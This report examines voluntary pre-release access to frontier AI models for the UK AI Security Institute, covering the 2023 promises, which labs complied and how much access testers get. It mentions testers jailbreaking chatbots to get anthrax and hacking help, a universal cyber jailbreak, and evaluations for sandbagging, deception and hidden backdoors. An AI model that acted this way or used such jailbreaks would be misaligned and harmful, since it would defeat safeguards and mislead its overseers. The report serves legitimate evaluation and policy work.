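# What frontier AI labs and the UK government gain from voluntary model access

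## The UK AI Security Institute and what makes access voluntary

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have let a British government body test those models, often before public release. No law requires these companies, the "frontier labs", to do so, and either side may stop at any time. The labs get expert testing and hope that ministers will treat them well in return. The government gets an early look at upcoming models and some chance of changing them.

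### The institute and its place in government

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers set up in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star. In November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, then called the AI Safety Institute.

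The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) housed the new institute and set out its role in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its three tasks were to evaluate advanced systems, do research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. The paper also stated that the institute was not a regulator.

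Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament, he maintained that these had always been the team's priorities and that its work did not centre on free speech or deciding what counts as bias. This is only partly consistent with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and discrimination, as one of four priorities for testing. Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic alongside the new name. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*,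 the agreement came from the government's Sovereign AI unit, and Amodei hoped it would lead to the use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in public services. The department that tested Anthropic's models was therefore also discussing what the company might supply.

UK AISI has grown quickly for a part of the civil service. It had just over 30 technical researchers when it published its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024). In its July annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. In an October speech as AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) still put the number of technical experts at over a hundred, so either growth has slowed or officials have stopped updating the figure. Pay for staff below senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year, and many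 of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

DSIT set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £60 million a year on average. The New York Times article gave a figure of £360 million in May 2026 without naming a period, which probably includes earlier years. The government promised another £120 million in October, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The two official sums also add up to £360 million, but the New York Times figure came five months before the October pledge. On any of these figures, UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

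On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments and gave responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Four months later the institute's website still described it as a research organisation within DSIT, in the footer beneath its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The footer is almost certainly out of date, because the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

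The Prime Minister could move the institute by announcement because it has no legal existence of its own. Shortly before the reorganisation, DSIT (2026) published a list of the bodies it answered for, including two executive agencies and several arm's-length bodies such as the research funder UKRI. UK AISI is not on the list, which places it inside the core department as a directorate. Ministers therefore answer for it directly, and an agreement with UK AISI is in substance an agreement with the government. It also has no special powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel companies to share models and that only legislation would change this.

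### What a model evaluation is, and why testers need the developer

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of what people can make it do. The founding paper named four areas to examine: how a system might help malicious actors, how it affects society, how secure it is, and whether it has abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that might lead people to lose control of it.

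Some tests measure capability. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Other tests measure safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. The New York Times reporter watched four testers try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused direct requests but eventually complied after the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

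Testers need the developer's cooperation because frontier labs keep their best models on their own servers. Once a lab has released a model, anyone can open an account and query it, and in April 2024 UK AISI ran a round of tests on publicly available models. It needs even less help with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The institute reports on its website that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Before a closed model is released, the lab has to give testers access, tell them which version they are testing, and do so early enough for them to finish.

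The lab's cooperation is still useful after a model is released. Without it, the lab's monitoring may block a tester's account for sending thousands of prompts in an attack, because this looks like abuse. Testers may also want a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them. According to the New York Times, testers do not get information about how the top models are trained.

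An evaluation sets a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, someone with more time or a better method may still succeed. DSIT warned in 2023 that evaluations may not find the full limits of a system's capabilities. How close testers get to those limits depends partly on how much time and access they have, and under a voluntary arrangement the lab decides both.

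### How binding an undertaking can be

Strictly speaking, access is voluntary when the lab can refuse or withdraw it without breaking any law. News reports tend to blur this by writing that companies have "agreed" or "committed" to testing, because those verbs cover undertakings that vary widely in how binding they are. The table ranks five such undertakings from weakest to strongest.

| Undertaking | Who can enforce it | What breach costs the lab |
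|---|---|---|
| A politician's report of a promise | Nobody | Some bad press, which the politician shares |
| A summit statement | Nobody; other participants can complain | Standing with several governments at once |
| A memorandum of understanding | Normally no court; ministers can respond politically | One government's goodwill and whatever comes with it |
| A contract | The other party, through the courts | Damages for proven loss; occasionally an order to perform |
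| A statutory duty | A regulator or prosecutor | Fines, orders, in some laws prosecution |

In 2023, Sunak announced that three labs would give "early or priority access" to their models. The commitment began as a politician's account of what the companies had promised, with no signed text to settle disputes. A company that later held back could say it had promised something narrower.

Summit statements at least have an agreed text, but it tends to be general because so many parties have to accept it. According to DSIT, the participants at Bletchley agreed that the safety of advanced AI is a shared responsibility at every step from early development to use. That statement specifies no model or date, and it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it.

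A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent between named parties, so it can be specific. UK AISI has one with Google DeepMind for joint research. Governments like these documents because they are quick to agree and usually not legally binding. Whether a given memorandum is binding depends on its wording, and parties can make single clauses binding, most often those on confidentiality. The law can then protect the lab's secrets but not the government's access. DSIT wrote in July 2026 that it had secured "access agreements" with the major developers, but that phrase does not show how binding they are. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the agreements as weak and concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

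A contract differs in that both sides intend it to be legally binding. A lab can choose whether to sign one, but once it has contracted to provide access, refusing would be a breach, so the access would no longer be voluntary in the strict sense. A contract might still protect the government less than expected, because English courts usually award money for loss, and the loss from a missed fortnight of testing is hard to value. The parties would have to agree a sum in advance, or the government would have to persuade a judge to order the lab to provide access.

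Only Parliament can create a statutory duty, which binds companies whether or not they agree to it. Britain has no such duty requiring labs to open their models to testers, but Australia is preparing one. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that firms there will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, under a regulator able to impose "significant penalties"; the government was still drafting the bills in November. A duty also needs someone to enforce it. In his October speech, Narayan gave the example of Parliament's early child labour laws, which achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. Enforcement would be difficult for Britain because most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China.

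The ranking measures the consequences of breaking an undertaking, not how often anyone breaks one. UK AISI tested more than 30 models although the labs had no duty to cooperate. The weakness of this arrangement showed in September 2026, when the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and nothing in British law could have restored it sooner.

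### Licences, audits and ordinary accounts

Unlike a drug company seeking to sell a new medicine, a lab that gives UK AISI a model for voluntary testing does not need its approval to release it. The founding paper ruled out labelling any system "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions, so a lab may launch a model while the tests are still running, or against the testers' advice. A company's announcement that UK AISI has tested its model therefore does not show whether UK AISI was satisfied with it.

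Ministers have been slow to change this. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and promised no new functions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that by August 2026, after a run of security incidents involving AI agents, the government had still not announced compulsory testing before release. The Commons committee wants something close to a licence. It proposes a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

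Taxpayers fund UK AISI, whereas in a paid audit the company under examination hires the examiner and negotiates the scope and fee. The government also pays for any outside help the institute needs. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a DSIT procurement notice, sought a contractor to help with evaluations. UK AISI's testers therefore don't face the familiar pressure on auditors to keep a client from taking its business elsewhere, but a displeased lab can still withhold its next model.

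Anyone can open an ordinary account and use a released model on the standard terms, with the safeguards switched on, so UK AISI needs no special permission to do so. The phrase "priority access", which the institute still uses when it recruits staff, can mean access before release or only better terms than the public gets. Better terms can allow a deeper test, but only access before release lets ministers learn what a model can do while the lab can still delay or change it.

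## The 2023 promises of priority access and what became of them

A speech Rishi Sunak gave in June 2023 left it unclear whether the labs had promised earlier access or merely better access. Ministers, MPs and researchers have since described the promise differently, and whether the labs kept it depends largely on whose description one uses.

### The Downing Street meeting and the London Tech Week speech

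Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May 2023. In their joint statement that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three chief executives agreed to "work closely with" the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became UK AISI. They also discussed voluntary measures their companies were considering. The statement does not mention access to models.

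Twenty months later, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from the economic opportunities to the risks, then got each of them to agree to let officials test their latest models before release. If this is right, the labs made the promise orally in May and the joint statement omitted it.

The promise first became public on 12 June, when Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three labs had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He did not specify whether the access would be early or priority, which models it would cover, how long before release it would come, or what form it would take. His stated aims were better evaluations and a better understanding of opportunities and risks, and the taskforce could have pursued much of this with released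 models. Engadget noted at the time, in *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*, that it was unclear what the companies would share.

The officials behind the phrase had not settled its meaning either. TIME reported that Downing Street had negotiated the wording with the labs but not the technical details. In the following weeks the government asked for the models' weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, and the labs refused. Officials dropped the request because they had decided that keeping the labs friendly mattered more than pressing them. They privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

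Shortly before the November summit, more than three months after Sunak announced the promise, the parties were still negotiating how much access it required. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* reported that negotiators were considering access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's servers. A source close to the discussions said that the companies were not being obstructive and had reasonable concerns.

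### What the Bletchley Park statement did and did not bind companies to do

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's conclusions, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, with Google and Google DeepMind listed separately. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but is not on this list.

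The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers and others must rigorously assess new models' risks before and after deployment. Developers accepted a responsibility to do their own safety testing, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place. Those evaluations "should" also happen at both stages.

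No company commits in the text to giving a government a model, and the text sets no notice period or consequence for refusing. Its verbs are mostly "recognise", "acknowledge" and "plan", and the only concrete step in it is Britain's creation of UK AISI. The companies did publicly accept that testing before release is the right practice and that governments have a part in it, so a government has grounds to complain if a company later denies either point.

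The statement also gives governments responsibility for evaluating models "developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States, so this wording gives the American government the first claim to ensure they are tested. Britain's claim to test American models rests on a weaker clause, which preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where the models are deployed. Few people remarked on this distinction in 2023, but it became more important when the White House made its request to the labs in September 2026.

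Ministers described the outcome in much firmer language. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models "before they are released" and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. In a press release from the same day, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Hassabis and Amodei both praised the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to a close partnership, but neither promised it access to a model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same release that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

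The government used its strongest wording a week later, in a written statement to MPs on 9 November, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). DSIT said the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and it welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with UK AISI to allow testing before deployment. The chair's statement contains neither commitment. Either the companies gave further assurances in private or DSIT overstated what they had said.

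Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, repeated the claim to MPs on 13 December, saying the companies had "voluntarily signed up" at Bletchley to allow pre-deployment testing (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). She used the agreement to explain why the government was not planning an AI bill. She argued that legislation takes about a year and that the next models would arrive within six months. The government therefore had a political reason to describe the promise as firm, since a weak one would have done little to justify delaying a law.

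### Whether the labs promised access before release

People who believe that the labs made such a promise disagree about which labs made it and when. Sunak named three labs in June. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described a commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, made before the summit, to give UK AISI pre-release access. According to a TIME profile of Matt Clifford, who led the summit negotiations for Britain, nine companies made the commitment at the summit itself. Nine matches the list in the chair's statement if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. These accounts probably don't rest on a common document, because if they did, they would at least agree on the signatories.

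In May 2024 the Commons science committee warned that UK AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models. It wanted the government to name any developer that refused access, and it regarded refusal as a breach of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley, according to National Technology News' *MPs say government must ‘fundamentally change’ the way it thinks about AI*.

The published text makes that accusation hard to support. A company that withheld a model in 2024 would have gone against a principle it had endorsed, but it would not have broken a specific commitment. Sunak's June wording doesn't help the committee much either, because a lab could point to the word "priority".

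There are still good reasons to think the labs gave some assurance about access before release. TIME's account of the May meeting supports this, and ministers made the claim to Parliament, where misleading MPs can have political consequences. None of the three labs seems to have publicly corrected the ministers, though they must have known about the claim. Their silence is only limited evidence, because they were still negotiating the details and had little to gain from contradicting a friendly prime minister.

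Most likely, the chief executives agreed in general terms to let officials test models before release, without discussing which models or how, and ministers then reported this loose oral assurance as an agreement. That would explain why the labs did not deny the promise and why they felt able to release models without keeping it.

### The first tests, 2024

UK AISI started testing models before release within months of its creation. Donelan told MPs in December 2023 that it had evaluated some existing models but that the next generation was not ready. By 5 February 2024 the institute was reporting that it had begun "pre-deployment testing of advanced AI systems", though it did not name them. One was probably Gemini Ultra, which Google released that month. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested it before launch.

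Other labs were slower to give access. That spring Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting UK AISI test them first. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March, also without pre-release testing by UK AISI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working with UK AISI on such testing, which he called a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, summarizing the press coverage, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had asked for, and concluded that the voluntary agreements were fraying.

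UK AISI gave its own account a few days later, in the progress report it published before a second summit, in Seoul. It acknowledged testing one frontier model before deployment, described "real engagement" from the leading companies on further tests, and promised to share more in due course. Officials seem to have meant this as a reply to the critics, but it fits the press reports fairly well. If three of four developers had not yet given access, we would expect about one early test. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute would not say which companies' models it had tested.

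The position improved in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clark wrote that August that his company had worked with UK AISI to test the model before deployment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quoted him in reporting that each company had signed a memorandum with the American institute. The memoranda were not legally binding, but the announcement specified access to models before and after public release. Britain's arrangement, announced 14 months earlier, still promised only "early or priority" access.

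By October the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was claiming "several pre-deployment tests" in a post on its methods. In November *Our First Year*, by its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported evaluations of 16 models and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials credited this to the institute being "world leading" and hoped to bring in more companies, something the promised legislation would make easier.

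The 16 models the institute has tested may include some that were already public, since it evaluates those too. TIME confirmed that at least three were tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned the tests in the documents they published with their models.

The institute also began testing models jointly with its American counterpart. In November 2024 they published their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October (UK AI Security Institute, 2024). A joint test of o1 followed in December. By the end of 2024, each of the three labs Sunak had named had given UK AISI at least one model before release.

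### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter from parliamentarians

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" on 25 March 2025, claiming that it beat competing models on industry benchmarks by a wide margin. It published no safety report with the model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) compared this with Google's July 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on all major public releases that went beyond the state of the art. Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, a short document on how a developer built and tested a model. One governance expert called it "meager". A longer report came in late June.

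Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust on 29 August, in an open letter organised and published by the campaign group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They based this accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies had signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatory companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The parliamentarians criticised Google for releasing a model without this information and for refusing to confirm whether UK AISI had tested it.

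Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The statement was accurate but included no dates. A company spokesperson separately told another reporter that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March.

That admission makes Gemini 2.5 Pro the clearest known exception, because the evidence doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and had apparently been the first of the three labs to give UK AISI early access to a model, but a good relationship and precedent did not guarantee access to the next major model.

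The parliamentarians' letter accused Google of failing to publish information it had pledged in Seoul to publish, a narrower complaint than much of the argument around it. Whether Google had also broken its 2023 promise to Sunak is a separate question, which depends on whether "priority" access after release was enough.

The "preview" label also caused difficulty, because a company that doesn't count a preview as deployment can release a model to the public and still say that testing before deployment lies ahead. The signatories therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. They also asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to say which agencies had tested each model and when. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported the same worry about how Google DeepMind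 releases models, but described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

OpenAI also cut back its disclosures. Nolan noted that it had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. A lab could use the same argument to narrow a promise of access. Nothing published in 2023 settles who decides which models count as frontier, and in practice the labs decide.

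### Gemini 3, Mythos and the refusal of a "running commentary"

By contrast, UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, and GPT-5, released in August. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it tested them repeatedly and had non-public access before deployment.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In a parliamentary question on 2 January 2026, the questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to that model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their most recent frontier models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied 12 days later that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that UK AISI would aim to publish results where it could (Parallel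 Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The question concerned models already on sale, so the commercial reason is harder to accept than it would be for an unannounced model, where a leak about the model's existence could help competitors. Narayan didn't explain what harm it would do to say whether the institute had seen one of the released models before its launch. There could be a security reason, since an official list would also show which models had gone untested. But the refusal also spares a lab embarrassment, and UK AISI has an interest in that. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME in January 2025, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime.

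The answer also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which Britain helped to broker. Under those commitments, the companies promised to disclose whether government institutes had taken part in their testing. The government now considers that information too sensitive to release itself, so readers have to rely on the companies for it.

The public record probably makes early access look more common than it is. Labs can mention their cooperation with UK AISI in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe risks and tests, and can leave the subject out if they did not cooperate. Cases of early access are therefore easy to find, while refusals come to light only through leaks or a company's own admission.

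The most prominent case of 2026 was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April but kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement, and since testing on that scale would normally take longer, it probably had the model beforehand. Mythos is an odd case for the 2023 promise because Anthropic was not planning a general release that the testing could come before.

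By that summer, only weeks before the September interruption, the arrangement looked fairly settled. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, reported in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all shared frontier models with the UK AI Security Institute before deployment, and referred to agreements reached "in recent months". The institute's recruitment material advertises "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" but does not claim access to all of them.

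### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI both appear in the chair's statement from Bletchley. UK AISI's May 2024 progress report also listed Meta among the companies that had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. There is little sign that either company has given the institute a model before release.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, gave Politico a reason for Meta's holding back in spring 2024. He said AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This fits the Bletchley wording, which gave each government the lead on models developed in its own country, better than it fits Sunak's account of the summit. Fortune later found the model card for Llama 4, Meta's frontier model of 2025, about as brief as the one Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

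Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so UK AISI could download and test them after release without asking. Yet early testing arguably mattered more for these models, because a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, whereas it can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

Even less is known about xAI. It was not one of the three labs in Sunak's June speech, and the accounts of early testing by Ilott and Leung and by CEPA do not name it, though neither account is presented as complete. Narayan had the chance to settle this for both companies in January 2026 and declined. No public evidence shows that either company gave early access, but this does not show that they refused.

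### The record by model

The table covers models for which someone has made a specific claim about pre-release access. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, so the table omits most of them.

| Model | Release | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind) | February 2024 | Yes | Three people who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | No | Politico |
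| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Yes | Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Jackson |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US institute | OpenAI, as reported by TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 25 March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Google DeepMind |
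| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Yes | Burges Salmon |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Yes | Burges Salmon |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Yes, but the minister did not confirm it | A parliamentary question, in Parallel Parliament |
| Newest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models as of January 2026 | Various | Not disclosed | Narayan's answer, in Parallel Parliament |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Announced April 2026, no public release | Access while the model was not public | The Star |

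Each developer and the institute both confirm the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the evidence for a test of Gemini Ultra comes from anonymous sources. Even confirmation that a test took place does not establish how many days the testers had.

### Two readings of the promise

No published document contains a promise by the labs to give UK AISI access to every frontier model before release. Sunak never said "every model", and the participants at Bletchley agreed only that testing before deployment should happen. If the promise is read that strictly, Google DeepMind's admission about Gemini 2.5 Pro is enough to show that it was broken. Press reports about Claude 3 point to an earlier breach by Anthropic, though on weaker evidence. If the promise also covered everyone at the Bletchley session, the labs' record looks worse, because there is no evidence that Meta or xAI took part in early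 testing.

On a loose reading, the labs promised UK AISI some access that was better or earlier than the public's, and the three labs Sunak named have kept that promise. Google DeepMind appears to have done so by February 2024, Anthropic by June and OpenAI by December. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro might count, if the institute got more access after the release than an ordinary customer would. But keeping such a loose promise shows little, because a lab could do so by raising the usage limit on a product already on sale. Only a complete refusal would clearly break it.

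DSIT's statement to Parliament on 9 November 2023 falls between the two and is closest to what ministers asked the public to believe. It said companies would work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". By that wording, the labs were late, since UK AISI could point to only a couple of early tests a year after Sunak's speech. From mid-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have allowed such testing for most of their flagship models, with no public evidence of a lapse before September 2026. Google DeepMind started earlier and missed one major model. The labs have mostly done what ministers said they would, but when they did not, the government had no agreed text to hold them to and chose not to complain in public.

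## What a lab hands over: timing, depth and the written agreements

In 2025 Google gave UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing it to the public, and Anthropic gave the institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies could call this access, but how much testers can learn depends on when they get the model, how long they keep it, which version it is, what they can do with it and what the lab explains about it. A lab can be generous on one of these without being generous on the others.

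In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to give labs, testers and policymakers a common vocabulary for these differences. They had in mind the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves that word largely undefined. They worked from published reports and standards, so some labs may give testers more access in private than their survey suggests.

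### Days before release and days of testing

Lead time is the gap between testers getting a model and its public release. Without it, testers have to work with the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues note that the product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that limits on how many requests a user can send may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

Testers need many attempts to find rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of tries, a tester who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing one, and needs about 300 tries to raise the chance to 95%. Even if 100 tries produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, which would matter a great deal in a product that answers millions of requests.

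In one to three weeks, testers can run tests they already have, try basic prompts and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, repeat failed ones or build good scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. A clean result after a week is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier lab that had given outside evaluators more than that, and some had given far less. Evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. For the joint British and American test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions only "a limited period of pre-deployment access". That paper comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),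 which houses the American institute.

Labs have reasons to keep the testing period short, since their staff have to support the testers and a long test can delay a launch. Labs also keep changing a model until its release, so the version testers receive 20 business days earlier may differ from the one customers get. A lab could reduce this problem by sending an early version for the long tests and the final one for a short retest, but this would take more staff time.

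Testers also need access after release. To repeat an experiment, they need the same model, even if the lab has since replaced it. Without it, they can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or from chance.

### Which version the testers get

Testing a model's capabilities requires a different version from testing its safeguards. To measure capability, testers need a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, with any separate filters switched off. If they have only the public version and it doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, they may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. To test the safeguards, they need the model with the safeguards it will have at launch.

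Checkpoints, the versions of a model a developer saves during training, let testers start earlier. The UK AI Security Institute has tested a pre-release "snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would act against its users' or developers' intentions. Such a test can show a problem while there is still time to fix it, but testers can't assume that a good result carries over to the final model.

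Labs have differed in how far they let testers remove safety filters. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that UK AISI had tested a "near-final model". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, speculates that the institute probably received only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The post contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of shallow access, but nobody outside the two organisations had better evidence.

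In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had tested its models in simulated computer networks with the company's cyber classifiers turned off. These classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The testers had also allowed internet access to better match the conditions of a real attacker, and the exercise led to a security incident.

Results from this kind of test can't be applied directly to the public product. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute stressed that its controlled tests did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It tested the safeguards separately and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards across many different requests, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. That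 is a clear failure of the safeguards, but a failed jailbreak would have shown less, because OpenAI had chosen the queries.

Testers can rank models without finding any model's upper limit, as long as each model gets similar time, tools and safeguard settings. For example, Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's cyber capabilities were above those of Opus 4.8 and below those of Mythos 5, based on its own tests and tests on UK AISI's simulated networks.

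### Queries, fine-tuning and a look inside

With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. They may also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Testers can use that reasoning to work out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). These three causes can look the same if testers see only the final answer.

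Even a patient tester can try only a tiny share of possible requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it by luck.

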